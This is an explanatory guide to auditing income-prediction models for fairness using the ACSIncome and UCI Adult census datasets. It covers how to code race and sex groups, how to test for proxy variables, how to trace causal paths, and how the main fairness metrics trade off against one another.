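ACSIncome is larger, but some of its groups are still small. *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact* (Rosenblatt, Stoyanovich and Musco, 2024) used 196,967 New York records from 2018 and kept all nine race codes. The five largest groups made up 70%, 12%, 8.6%, 5.6% and 2.9% of the sample. The other four together made up roughly 1%, or about 2,000 people.

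Simson and colleagues suspect that many researchers use two groups partly for convenience, because their methods are then easier to apply and compare. Kher's team, for example, proved its main theoretical results for two groups only. Its upper bound on the resources needed to find the best model increases as the smaller group's share falls, because a rare group supplies few observations to learn from.

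Simson's team accepts that results for small groups can be unstable and sees no easy solution, but recommends publishing them with a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. This seems better than merging groups in most cases, because a merged "other" category contains people who may have little in common, and a reader cannot recover the separate results from it. An auditor can also enlarge small groups by combining several survey years or states, but this mixes people whose circumstances differ.

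Some mergers make sense regardless of group size. RAC1P codes 3, 4 and 5 separate American Indians and Alaska Natives partly by whether they named a tribe, and federal statistics normally put all three codes in one category. Combining them loses much less information than grouping them with Pacific Islanders and people of two or more races.

Privacy is another reason to merge small groups, because a published figure about very few people may reveal something about one of them. One alternative is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to results that removing any one person would hardly change them. The noise needed for a group's average grows as the group shrinks, and is roughly 100 times larger for 100 people than for 10,000.

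Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend calculating a separate estimate for each group and combining them into a population average. Each person belongs to only one group, so the separate estimates together give the same privacy guarantee as a single estimate for everyone. In the team's tests on the New York records, the method reduced errors for individual groups and sometimes improved the population averages for schooling and working hours. It worked less well for income in dollars, because a few very high incomes require much more noise. An audit that publishes only rates, such as the share predicted to be high earners, avoids this problem. The Commerce Department's 2026 ban on noise infusion restricts the Census Bureau's publications, but a company could still use the method for its own audit.

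Merging groups can also hide differences in privacy risk, because a small group's high risk is averaged with the lower risk of the others. Naidu measures how much more accurate a model is on a group's training records than on its test records. A large difference suggests that the model has memorised some of the training data, which makes it easier for an attacker to work out who was in it.

### Changes to the official categories

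In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised the standards for race and ethnicity in federal statistics. The revised standards replace the separate questions on Hispanic origin and race with one question that allows several answers. They also add a category for Middle Eastern or North African people, who no longer count as White by definition. The seven main categories are:

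- American Indian or Alaska Native
- Asian
- Black or African American
- Hispanic or Latino
- Middle Eastern or North African
- Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander
- White

OMB gave agencies until March 2029 to comply and later extended the deadline by six months. In 2024, the Census Bureau planned to introduce the new question in the 2027 ACS and release the first results in 2028. In December 2025, however, the government's chief statistician, Mark Calabria, said that the Trump administration was reviewing the revision. Auditors should therefore check the questionnaire for the survey year they are using rather than rely on the announced timetable.

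A new question can change a measured gap even if nobody's income changes. In the invented California example, the gap between White people and everyone else was 8 points when half of Hispanic people counted as White, and 23 points when they formed a separate group. A similar change in how people answer, or in how the bureau classifies their answers, could look like a sudden increase in discrimination.

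The 2020 census kept separate questions on race and Hispanic origin but changed their design and how the Census Bureau processed the answers. The number of Hispanic people recorded as White alone fell from 26.7 million in 2010 to 12.6 million, although the Hispanic population grew from 50.5 to 62.1 million. The share of the whole population recorded as having two or more races rose from 2.9% to 10.2%. The bureau attributed much of this increase to the new design and processing, and it made the same changes to the ACS in 2020. An audit that compares the 2018 ACSIncome data with a 2021 file therefore compares differently defined groups, even though the variable is still called RAC1P.

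Race coding changed in a smaller way between UCI Adult and ACSIncome. Ding and colleagues compared true positive rates for White and Black people in 1994 and 2018. People of mixed race could be in either group in the 1994 data but had their own code in the 2018 data.

When a census question changes, no recoding can make the old and new answers fully comparable, because nobody knows how each person would have answered the other version. The most reliable solution is to ask the same people both versions and measure how their answers differ. Without such data, an auditor can repeat the comparison with several plausible groupings and see whether the conclusion changes.

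### What an audit report should record

A dataset's name is not enough to identify the groups. Among 262 prediction experiments, Simson and colleagues found 23 that gave too little information to work out the protected attributes. Even a clear description can be wrong. Many papers audit the German Credit dataset by sex, but Fabris and colleagues note that, according to its documentation, sex cannot be reliably recovered from the file. Simson's team found this mistake in 10 of the 22 papers it checked. An auditor should therefore look up each code in the survey's documentation before using it.

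For the California data, a sufficient record might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Source | 2018 one-year ACS, California; variables SEX, RAC1P and HISP (Hispanic origin) |
| Survey question | Separate questions on Hispanic origin and race; more than one race allowed |
| Grouping rule | Hispanic people of any race form one group; among the rest, codes 1, 2 and 6 are White, Black and Asian, and all other codes are "other" |
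| Reason for merging | Too few high earners in the test data for separate true positive rates |
| People removed | None because of race or sex |
| Group sizes | Number of people and of high earners per group, in the training and test data |
| Gap | Largest minus smallest, with the rate for every group |
| Other codings tried | White against Black; all nine race codes without Hispanic origin |

The auditor should choose the main coding before seeing the model's results, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the grouping that gives the most convenient gap.

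## Testing for proxy variables

Deleting the sex or race column often does little to stop a model from discriminating on that basis, because other inputs carry some of the same information. An input that can stand in for a protected attribute is called a proxy variable.

### Deleting the sex column

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, compared the income gap between men and women in UCI Adult with the gap in models' predictions. In the data, women's rate of high income divided by men's, known as the disparate impact ratio, is 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.38). Equal rates would give a ratio of 1. The team trained a logistic regression, a decision tree, boosted trees and a neural network, and the ratio was even lower in all four models' predictions.

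A model can widen a gap like this by turning probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. In an extreme case, 60% of men and 40% of women are high earners, and sex is the model's only input. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67 in the data. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the model predicts high income for every man and no woman, so the ratio in its predictions is zero. The effect on UCI Adult is much smaller but in the same direction. All the models misclassified high earners more often than low earners, and this imbalance was stronger among women.

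Besse's team repeated the experiment with a random sample of men equal in number to the women and got very similar results, so the smaller number of women in the file was not the cause.

The team then deleted the sex column and retrained three of the models. Accuracy and the disparate impact ratio both stayed almost the same. The team thinks the models reconstruct sex from the other columns. The result is more striking because the team had dropped the relationship column, with its "Husband" and "Wife" categories, as redundant before any of these experiments.

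A gap between predictions for men and women can also remain after sex is deleted from the inputs, even if the model does not reconstruct sex from other variables. If men work longer hours and long hours predict high income, a model that uses only hours will predict high income more often for men. The deletion experiment cannot show whether a model uses hours as a proxy for sex or only as a predictor of income, a difference that would matter a great deal to a lender defending its model.

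Deleting a protected attribute can have some effect. In Kher and colleagues' Californian experiment, the gap between racial groups was about five points smaller without race as an input. Lenders also have legal reasons to leave protected attributes out. Zhou and Mareček's *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) quotes a US rule that generally bars creditors from even collecting an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions for testing compliance with fair lending law. An auditor needs the protected attribute for most of the tests below, so it should stay in the test data even if the model never uses it.

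### Flipping a person's recorded sex

Another common test is to change one person's recorded sex, keep everything else the same and rerun the model. If the prediction changes, the model has used sex directly. Investigators have long tested employers and landlords in a similar way, by presenting them with pairs of people who differ only in the protected attribute. According to Besse's team, French courts have accepted such evidence since 2006.

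The method works less well on models. When Besse and colleagues tried it on UCI Adult, they found no discrimination, because the other columns already contained the information about sex. A model trained without a sex column passes automatically because it has no sex value to flip.

Flipping one column can also create an unrealistic person. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a man who reasons that, as a woman, he would be 190 cm tall and weigh 85 kg, which is typical for a man but very unusual for a woman. Flipping the sex of a married mechanic who works 55 hours a week in census data similarly creates an unusual woman. The model may treat her just like the man, but that reveals little about how it treats the women in the data.

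De Lara's team proposes matching the distribution of men to the distribution of women using optimal transport, which converts one distribution into another with the least total change. If weekly hours were the only feature, this method would match a man at the 80th percentile of men's hours to a woman at the 80th percentile of women's hours, even if she works fewer hours. The auditor then compares the model's predictions for the two. The comparisons are realistic, but the method counts every difference between the groups as part of the change of sex, including differences an auditor might consider legitimate.

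A developer can also build a model to pass the flip test. Besse's team did so in three steps:

1. Train a model on all the inputs, including sex.
2. For each person, run the model twice, once with the recorded sex and once with the opposite one.
3. Give the person the better of the two predictions.

Both versions of a person now receive the same prediction, so a flip can't change it. But the team found that this barely changed the error rates or the disparate impact ratio. A company could therefore present a perfect result on the flip test even if its model predicted high income far less often for women than for men.

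### The likely proxies

| Input | Possible information | In UCI Adult | In ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Sex | "Husband" and "Wife" are separate categories | Kept, but one code covers husbands and wives |
| Marital status | Sex, in part | Yes | Yes |
| Occupation | Sex, in part | Yes, in 14 broad categories | Yes, in hundreds of detailed codes |
| Weekly hours | Sex, in part | Yes | Yes |
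| Place of birth | Race and ethnicity, in part | Yes, as native country | Yes |

The relationship column in UCI Adult is the clearest proxy, since "Husband" and "Wife" reveal a person's sex. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy Fairness*, removed sex and race from the inputs but noted that the "Husband" and "Wife" categories remained. The problem is smaller in ACSIncome, though the column may still carry some information about sex if couples tend to list the husband as the household's reference person.

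Several columns together can predict a protected attribute such as sex, even when each column alone predicts it poorly. Many men are divorced, many work part-time and some are clerks, but a divorced part-time clerk is probably a woman. The first formal test therefore uses all the inputs at once.

### Step 1: predict the protected attribute

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposed training a model to guess the protected attribute from the other inputs. If no model can guess people's sex from those inputs, decisions based on them cannot differ much by sex.

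Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of success here. In UCI Adult, a model that always guesses "man" is right two times out of three. Feldman's team used the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates in the two groups:

balanced error = ½ × (share of women guessed to be men + share of men guessed to be women)

Always guessing "man" gives a balanced error of ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

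The team then linked this error to the "80% rule", a US guideline under which a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 or less is a warning sign. Let *β* be the share of women who receive the favourable decision. If the ratio is 0.8 or less, the men's share must be at least 1.25*β*. Now use the decision itself to guess each person's sex, with "man" for everyone who gets the favourable decision and "woman" for everyone else. This guess is wrong for a share *β* of the women and for at most 1 − 1.25*β* of the men, so:

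balanced error ≤ ½ × (*β* + 1 − 1.25*β*) = ½ − *β*/8

Any decision that breaks the 80% rule can therefore be used to guess sex with an error no higher than this limit. If the best possible guesser has a higher error, no decision with that *β* can break the rule.

About 11% of women in UCI Adult are high earners, and with *β* = 0.11 the limit is 48.6%. A model that guesses sex only slightly better than a coin toss is therefore enough for the data to fail.

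Feldman and colleagues tested the method on UCI Adult and two other datasets, before and after altering the inputs to hide the protected attribute. Almost none of the data that passed led to a ratio below 0.8, and the few exceptions were close to the threshold. But they had first removed every variable without a natural order from UCI Adult, because their method of altering the data needs ordered values. The removed variables included marital status, occupation and relationship, which are some of the strongest proxies in the file. An auditor who keeps them should expect a lower balanced error.

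A pass is also less reassuring than it looks, because *β* depends on the decision as well as the data. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) points out that a decision can have a severe disparate impact even when its balanced error is close to 50%. If a model selects 1% of men and no women, the disparate impact ratio is zero, but guessing sex from the decision gives a balanced error of 49.5%, above the 48.6% limit. The auditor should therefore use a low estimate of *β* if the model might select very few people.

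A failed test shows only that the inputs contain enough information for a biased decision. The income model may not use it, so the next step is to test the model itself.

### Step 2: remove or shuffle the suspects

An auditor can delete a suspected proxy column and retrain the model to measure the gap a new model would have without it. To test how much the existing model depends on the column, the auditor can instead shuffle its values among the people in the test data, so that each person gets somebody else's hours or occupation.

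Both methods can mislead when columns overlap. If an auditor deletes only marital status from UCI Adult, the model can recover most of it from the relationship column, so the gap may hardly change, which would make marital status look harmless. Shuffling marital status alone creates records of people who have never married but are listed as "Husband", and the model's predictions for them mean little. It is better to delete overlapping columns together, or to shuffle them together, keeping each pair of values intact.

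The auditor should record accuracy as well as the gap each time, because Le Quy and colleagues warn that removing every feature correlated with a protected attribute might drastically reduce the usefulness of the data. Removing sex, race and the five suspected proxies in the table above from ACSIncome leaves only age, class of worker and schooling, which also carry some information about sex or race.

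### Step 3: divide the gap among the features

The measured effect of deleting a column depends on which other columns are present. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, accounts for this by averaging a column's effect over every order in which the columns could be added.

Suppose a model has a gap of 6 points between men and women when it uses only hours, 10 points when it uses only marital status, and 12 points when it uses both. Hours contribute 6 points if added first and 2 if added second, for an average of 4. Marital status contributes 10 points if added first and 6 if added second, for an average of 8. The two averages add up to the full gap of 12.

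Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied this method to the gap in true positive rates on UCI Adult, using a combination of five models with four inputs. They reported the results relative to a random guess with a true positive rate of 50%. Converted to percentage points, they are roughly:

| Feature | Contribution to the gap between men and women |
|---|---|
| Age | +21.5 |
| Weekly hours | +14.0 |
| Years of education | +3.4 (not statistically significant) |
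| Marital status | −14.8 |
| Total | 24.1 |

The negative figure for marital status is surprising for such an obvious proxy. It means that marital status improved the detection of high earners more among women than among men, which narrowed the gap in true positive rates. An auditor who deleted the column as a precaution could have widened that gap. The figure does not measure the effect of marital status on the demographic parity gap, which the column may well widen.

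The result also depends on the set-up. The team compared five rules for dividing the gap. Four gave marital status a clearly negative contribution, and the fifth put it near zero. The team also cites earlier work that identified proxies such as marital status as the main source of unfairness. Adding occupation and relationship to the inputs could change all the contributions.

Auditors sometimes make the mistake of looking only at the Shapley value of the sex column. In the usual version of the method, a column the model ignores has a value of zero, even if the model uses other columns that contain the same information.

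### Step 4: test the explanations

Shapley values can also explain single predictions. For one person, a model's score might be above average by 0.10 because of schooling and below average by 0.04 because of hours. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, used these explanations to build a test that they call the Equal Treatment Inspector. It works as follows:

1. Train the income model on a third of the data.
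2. Calculate the Shapley values of its predictions for another third, and train a second model, the inspector, to guess each person's group from them.
3. On the last third, measure how well the inspector distinguishes the groups.

The measure is the AUC, the probability that the inspector gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. A value of 0.5 means the inspector separates the groups no better than chance.

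Explanations are used because differences between groups can cancel out in the final prediction. A model might lower women's scores because of hours worked and raise them by the same amount because of education. The model would then predict high earnings equally often for men and women, but the inspector could still tell them apart from the explanations. If the explanations do not differ between groups at all, neither do the predictions, because each prediction is the sum of the values in its explanation plus a constant.

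On ACSIncome, Mougan's team compared the inspector with a similar test that used only the final predictions:

| Groups compared | AUC from explanations | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Asian and Other | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| White and Other | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Asian and Black | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| White and Black | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Black and mixed race | 0.60 | 0.52 |

When the team assigned people to groups at random, the AUC from explanations was 0.50, as expected. The most interesting row compares Black and mixed-race people, whose predictions are almost indistinguishable even though the explanations for them differ.

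The inspector also avoids a weakness of step 1. In an experiment with artificial data, Mougan and colleagues included an input that was related to the protected attribute but irrelevant to the outcome. Tests on the inputs raised a false alarm, while the inspector's score correctly stayed near 0.5.

However, a low AUC may only mean that the inspector is weak. For one boosted-tree model of income, the AUC was 0.63 with a decision tree as the inspector and 0.82 with logistic regression. The team recommends using whichever inspector gives the highest AUC.

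Identifying the responsible feature is harder. In the main ACSIncome experiment, education stood out as a proxy for race, and weekly hours mattered less. In a separate analysis of White and "Other" people with linear models, the inspector's largest weights were on class of worker and marital status, and its weight on education was close to zero. The analyses used different models and measures, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but neither establishes which column an auditor should worry about.

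The name "equal treatment" can also be misleading. Suppose a model adds the same amount to the prediction for anyone with a degree, and degrees are more common in one group. The explanations will then differ between the groups, so the model will fail the test, even though most people would say it treats everyone alike. Whether this failure matters depends on whether a degree is a fair reason to predict a higher income, which no statistical test can decide.

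### Proxy or legitimate reason?

Weekly hours are the best example of the difficulty. They carry information about sex, but people who work more hours also usually earn more as a result. One response is to compare men and women only when they work similar hours. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues call this "conditional statistical parity", which relaxes the requirement for equal rates overall. In 2013, Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders set out a related approach that divides a gap into an "explainable" part and a remainder.

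Here is an invented example:

| Weekly hours | Share of men | Share of women | Men predicted high | Women predicted high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 80% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Under 40 | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% |

Overall, the model predicts high income for 42% of men and 25% of women, a gap of 17 points. The explainable part is the gap that would remain if both sexes had the same rate at each level of hours, halfway between the men's and the women's. These shared rates are 45% for long hours and 10% for short hours. With them, the model would predict high income for 38% of men and 27.5% of women. Hours therefore explain 10.5 points of the gap and leave 6.5 unexplained.

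Even this simple calculation requires choosing whose rates to apply to everybody. Hours would explain 12 points with the men's rates but only 9 with the women's.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a more flexible test for ranked lists, such as job applicants in order of preference. The test removes whatever the relevant features can predict from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then checks whether what remains of the two is related. The auditor does not need access to the model, but must decide which features are relevant.

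People disagree about whether to accept hours worked as a legitimate predictor of income. Some accept them because a model that ignored hours would overestimate the income of part-time workers of both sexes. Others object that hours may themselves result from unequal treatment, for example if an employer offers full-time posts mainly to men, or if women do most of the unpaid care at home. Comparing men and women who work the same hours then hides the inequality that the auditor wanted to find.

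Occupation raises the same question, and its categories are also broad. UCI Adult's "Exec-managerial" category covers both the manager of a small shop and the head of a large company. If a model predicts high earnings more often for men in this category than for women, the reason could be bias in the model or a difference in seniority that the dataset does not record. That difference could itself result from biased promotions.

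Explaining a gap statistically is also much easier than justifying it. If an auditor compared only people in the same relationship category, the gap between married men and women would disappear, because neither "Husband" nor "Wife" includes anyone of the opposite sex to compare. This would not be evidence that the model is fair.

US employment law offers one way to decide whether a proxy is acceptable. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the company required high-school diplomas and intelligence tests, which were correlated with race. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though these requirements did not mention race. Feldman and colleagues note that an employer can defend such a requirement by showing a business necessity. Correlation with race therefore does not rule out a requirement if the employer can show that it serves the job.

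### Tracing causal paths

Causal analysis tries to separate the acceptable and unacceptable parts of a feature's influence. The researcher draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, marks some of the paths from sex to income as unfair, and estimates how much of the income gap passes along them.

The strictest version is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would be the same if they had been of the opposite sex, including all the changes in schooling, work and family that would have followed. The flip test, by contrast, changes only the sex column. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) also describes a path-specific version, in which only the effects of sex along chosen causal paths have to disappear.

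Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, applied the path-specific idea to UCI Adult. Their diagram connects sex to income directly and through marital status, education and a group of job features (occupation, hours and type of employer). They disallowed the direct path and every path through marital status, and allowed the rest. Whether hours act as a proxy or a legitimate reason therefore depends on the path. The effect on a woman's income counts as unfair if she works fewer hours because she is married, but is allowed if her sex affects her hours other than through marriage.

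They estimated that a woman's odds of high income would be more than three times higher if her sex and marital status were what they would have been for a man. In UCI Adult, 11% of women are high earners. Tripling women's odds would raise that share to about 27%, not far below the roughly 30% for men.

When Nabi and Shpitser removed the disallowed effects from the model, its accuracy fell from 82% to 72%, below the roughly 76% achieved by predicting "low income" for everyone. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa (2018) disallowed the same paths in nearly the same diagram, with hidden variables added. Accuracy started at a similar 82.9%, but after 20,000 training steps the fair version was no more accurate than a dummy classifier.

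These losses are large, but accuracy is an awkward measure here because the test labels record what people actually earned, including the effects that the researchers regard as unfair. A model that predicts incomes without those effects is bound to disagree with some labels. Still, the results show how much of the predictable variation in income is tied to sex and marital status in this dataset.

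### How the diagram changes the answer

These figures all depend on the arrows in the causal diagram, and researchers disagree about where to draw them. *Causal Inference with Conditional Front-Door Adjustment and Identifiable Variational Autoencoder* (2023) reports a 2017 analysis of UCI Adult by Zhang and colleagues, who found that sex had a direct effect of 0.025 and an indirect effect through marital status of 0.175. With a limit of 0.05, they concluded that there was indirect but not direct discrimination. The 2023 paper replaces their diagram with one in which a hidden "stereotype" affects income, and treats marital status, relationship, education, hours, occupation and type of employer as proxies for it. Hours and occupation, which Nabi and Shpitser partly allowed, are therefore treated as entirely suspect.

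*Causal Multi-Level Fairness* (2020) starts from Chiappa's diagram but treats marital status as a protected attribute alongside sex. Unequal treatment of married and single people then counts as unfair in its own right.

Software can propose a diagram from the data, but it cannot establish that the diagram is correct. *D-BIAS* (2022) describes a tool that lets users inspect and correct an automatically generated diagram. On UCI Adult, the software wrongly drew an arrow from marital status to gender. With the arrow in that direction, no effect of sex can pass through marital status, so the diagram excludes the effect that Zhang's team measured at 0.175. After the correction, the two most important paths from gender to income both ran through marital status.

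The software made this mistake because a correlation between two variables looks the same whichever one is the cause. Patterns among three or more variables sometimes reveal the direction, but often do not. Common sense is enough to settle the direction in this case, but it helps less with education and marriage, where each can plausibly affect the other. *Causal Humility* (2026) ran three widely used discovery methods on the same UCI Adult features and found that an explanation could be visible with one method, absent with another and unresolved with a third.

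UCI Adult also leaves out some paths completely, because it includes only people who worked in the past year. If marriage or childbirth leads a woman to leave paid work for longer than that, she is not in the file, so analysts cannot measure this effect from the remaining columns, whatever diagram they use.

### Why the choice cannot be avoided

One could reasonably conclude from these disagreements that auditors should avoid causal diagrams. De Lara and colleagues make a practical case for this, arguing that a full causal model requires the equations behind the arrows and the distribution of the hidden variables, and that nobody knows either for census data.

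The reply is that the simpler tests also decide which influences of sex are acceptable, only without saying so:

| Test | Influences of sex that it accepts |
|---|---|
| Deleting or flipping the sex column | All except the direct use of that column |
| Comparing people with the same hours and occupation | Those that work through hours and occupation |
| Nabi and Shpitser's path analysis | Those through education and job features that bypass marital status |
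| Demographic parity | None |

An auditor who rejects the diagram still has to pick a row. The diagram at least makes the choice visible, so others can object to a particular arrow or path.

The right choice also depends on what the model is for. An employer checking for equal pay has good reason to compare people who work the same hours, but should be wary of accepting job grade as a feature if the employer controls promotions. A lender that estimates income may have a good case for using hours and a much weaker one for using marital status, which US fair lending law protects. The auditor should write down the reason for accepting each feature before measuring the gap, and report the gap with and without adjusting for the disputed features. In the invented example above, the auditor would report a gap of 17 points without adjusting for hours and 6.5 points after adjusting for them.

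## Choosing a fairness metric

The proxy tests above mostly compared how often a model predicts high income for each group. An auditor could instead compare how often the model is wrong about each group, or how often its predictions of high income are right. The same model can look fair by one of these measures and unfair by another, and better engineering usually cannot fix this because the conflict is mathematical.

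Take 1,000 men, of whom 300 are high earners, and 1,000 women, of whom 110 are. These invented base rates, 30% and 11%, are close to those in UCI Adult. A model identifies 60% of the high earners in each group and wrongly predicts high income for 8% of the low earners in each:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High earners predicted high | 180 | 66 |
| High earners predicted low | 120 | 44 |
| Low earners predicted high | 56 | 71 |
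| Low earners predicted low | 644 | 819 |
| Everyone predicted high | 236 (23.6%) | 137 (13.7%) |
| Share of high predictions that are right | 76% | 48% |

### Demographic parity

Writing P(A | B) for the share of people in B for whom A is true, the demographic parity gap in this example is:

gap = P(predicted high | man) − P(predicted high | woman) = 23.6% − 13.7% = 9.9 points

The disparate impact ratio divides the rates instead:

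ratio = 13.7% / 23.6% = 0.58

Demographic parity holds when the gap is 0 and the ratio is 1. Otherwise, the two measures can rank models differently. A lender that approves 2% of men and 1% of women has a gap of one percentage point and a ratio of 0.5, while a lender that approves 60% of men and 50% of women has a gap of ten points and a ratio of 0.83.

The main advantage of demographic parity is that it doesn't require true incomes, so an auditor who distrusts the label can still use it. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) also lists as an advantage that regulators can check it easily. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the metric well suited to hiring and university admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions.

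Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to demographic parity that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues raised in 2012. The first is that it ignores who gets selected. To match the men's rate, the model in the table would have to predict high income for another 99 women. Picking them at random from the 863 women with low predictions would satisfy the metric, though only about five would be high earners. The second objection is that a perfect model fails the metric. It would predict high income for 30% of men and 11% of women, a gap of 19 points, almost twice that of the model in the table.

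### The four-fifths rule

The 80% rule in Feldman and colleagues' proxy test is also called the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. Under the paragraph reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), the agencies will generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. An employer that selected staff with the model in the table would be well below that threshold.

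The guidelines also caution about small numbers. If an employer hires four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. In such cases, the agencies may consider results over a longer period or the effects of the same procedure elsewhere. With large numbers, the rule can be too lenient. An employer that hires 60% of 10,000 men and 50% of 10,000 women passes, although chance would almost never produce such a difference.

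*Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* calls the four-fifths rule a crude test and stresses that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. A low ratio is only a reason to look more closely at a hiring practice.

Outside hiring, 0.8 has no official standing, but *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the rule as a general convention in fairness research. *Aequitas* (2018), which introduced an audit toolkit, applied the same limit to error rates in the COMPAS data. The hiring guidelines give no reason to apply it to false positive rates. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its part of the guidelines in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

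The ratio also depends on which outcome counts as favourable. If a benefit goes to people with a low predicted income, 76.4% of men and 86.3% of women qualify. Men are then the disadvantaged group, and the ratio is 0.89. The predictions therefore pass the four-fifths rule for this benefit, although they fail it for loans.

### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

Hardt and colleagues wanted a criterion that a perfect model would pass. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in each group:

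P(predicted high | high earner, man) = P(predicted high | high earner, woman)

In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. It requires nothing for people who would default. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, a condition that *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) calls "predictive equality". The model in the table satisfies equalised odds exactly.

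When equalised odds holds, the demographic parity gap depends only on the shared error rates and the base rates:

gap = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates = 0.52 × 19 points = 9.9 points

The gap is therefore zero only if the groups have equal base rates or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the model identifies high earners no better than chance. When base rates differ between groups, as they do in UCI Adult, no useful model can satisfy both criteria exactly.

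Error-rate metrics also require knowing the true outcomes. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) advises against these metrics where nobody is likely to observe those outcomes. A lender, for example, does not find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. This difficulty is easy to miss when working with census data, because every row includes the person's income.

Another weakness of error-rate metrics is that they only measure how well predictions match the label, even if the label reflects discrimination. If employers underpay women, a model that predicts the resulting incomes perfectly will still satisfy equalised odds.

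### Equal precision and calibration

Precision is the share of high predictions that are right:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Equal precision, also called predictive parity, requires the share of predicted high earners who are in fact high earners to be the same in each group. In the example, this share is 180/236 = 76% for men and 66/137 = 48% for women. A loan officer who relied on the model would be wrong about more than half of the women it predicts to be high earners, and would have reason to trust its predictions for women less.

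Calibration within groups applies a similar idea to scores. For each group and every score *r*:

P(high earner | score = *r*, group) = *r*

If an income model is calibrated within groups, 70% of the women with a score of 0.7 should be high earners, and so should 70% of the men with that score. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that without calibration, decision-makers have an incentive to treat men and women with the same score differently. Chouldechova's definition is slightly weaker, because the share of high earners at each score must be the same in both groups but need not equal the score.

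A calibrated model can still have unequal precision across groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women score above the decision threshold, and each of them scores either 0.6 or 0.9. If 50 of the men and 80 of the women score 0.6, precision is 75% for men and 66% for women.

Calibration also allows blatant discrimination. In the example, a model that gives every woman a score of 0.11 is perfectly calibrated for women, yet with a threshold of 0.5 it never predicts high income for a woman. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a more realistic case, in which a bank scores applicants only by zip code. If Black and white applicants in the same area default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with many defaults. This closely resembles redlining, which is illegal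 in US banking.

### Individual fairness

All of these metrics compare group averages, so a model can satisfy them while treating two almost identical people very differently. Dwork's team proposed that similar people should receive similar predictions. For scores, this means that for any two people *x* and *y*:

|score(*x*) − score(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *d* measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision. If two saleswomen differ only by one working hour a week and *d* puts them 0.02 apart, their scores may differ by at most 0.02. The auditor has to choose *d* rather than a protected attribute, and Hardt and colleagues note that a suitable measure can be hard to find. Deciding whether a mechanic who works 45 hours a week is similar to a nurse who works 35 raises the same dispute as deciding which features are legitimate reasons for a prediction.

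### Why equal precision conflicts with equal error rates

A short derivation explains why the women's predictions in the example are so much less reliable than the men's. In a group with base rate *b*, true positives make up *b* × TPR of the whole group, and false positives make up (1 − *b*) × FPR. Dividing the second by the first gives the number of wrong high predictions for each right one:

(1 − precision) / precision = [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × [FPR / TPR]

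Solving for the false positive rate gives the identity that Chouldechova used:

FPR = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate (TPR) but different base rates, their false positive rates (FPRs) must differ. To raise women's precision to the men's 76% while keeping their TPR at 60%, the model would have to cut their FPR from 8% to 2.3%. Keeping the FPR at 8% and raising the TPR instead would require a TPR of 208%, which is impossible.

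Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that high-risk labels were equally reliable for both groups.

Both claims were correct. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants, of whom 51% of the Black and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a tool with equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also had a higher true positive rate for Black defendants, which widened the difference.

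Under the identity, the conflict disappears in two cases. The first is when both groups have the same base rate. The second is when the model makes no false positives, because precision is then 100% in both groups whatever their base rates. A perfect model would meet the second condition, but census features cannot predict income perfectly.

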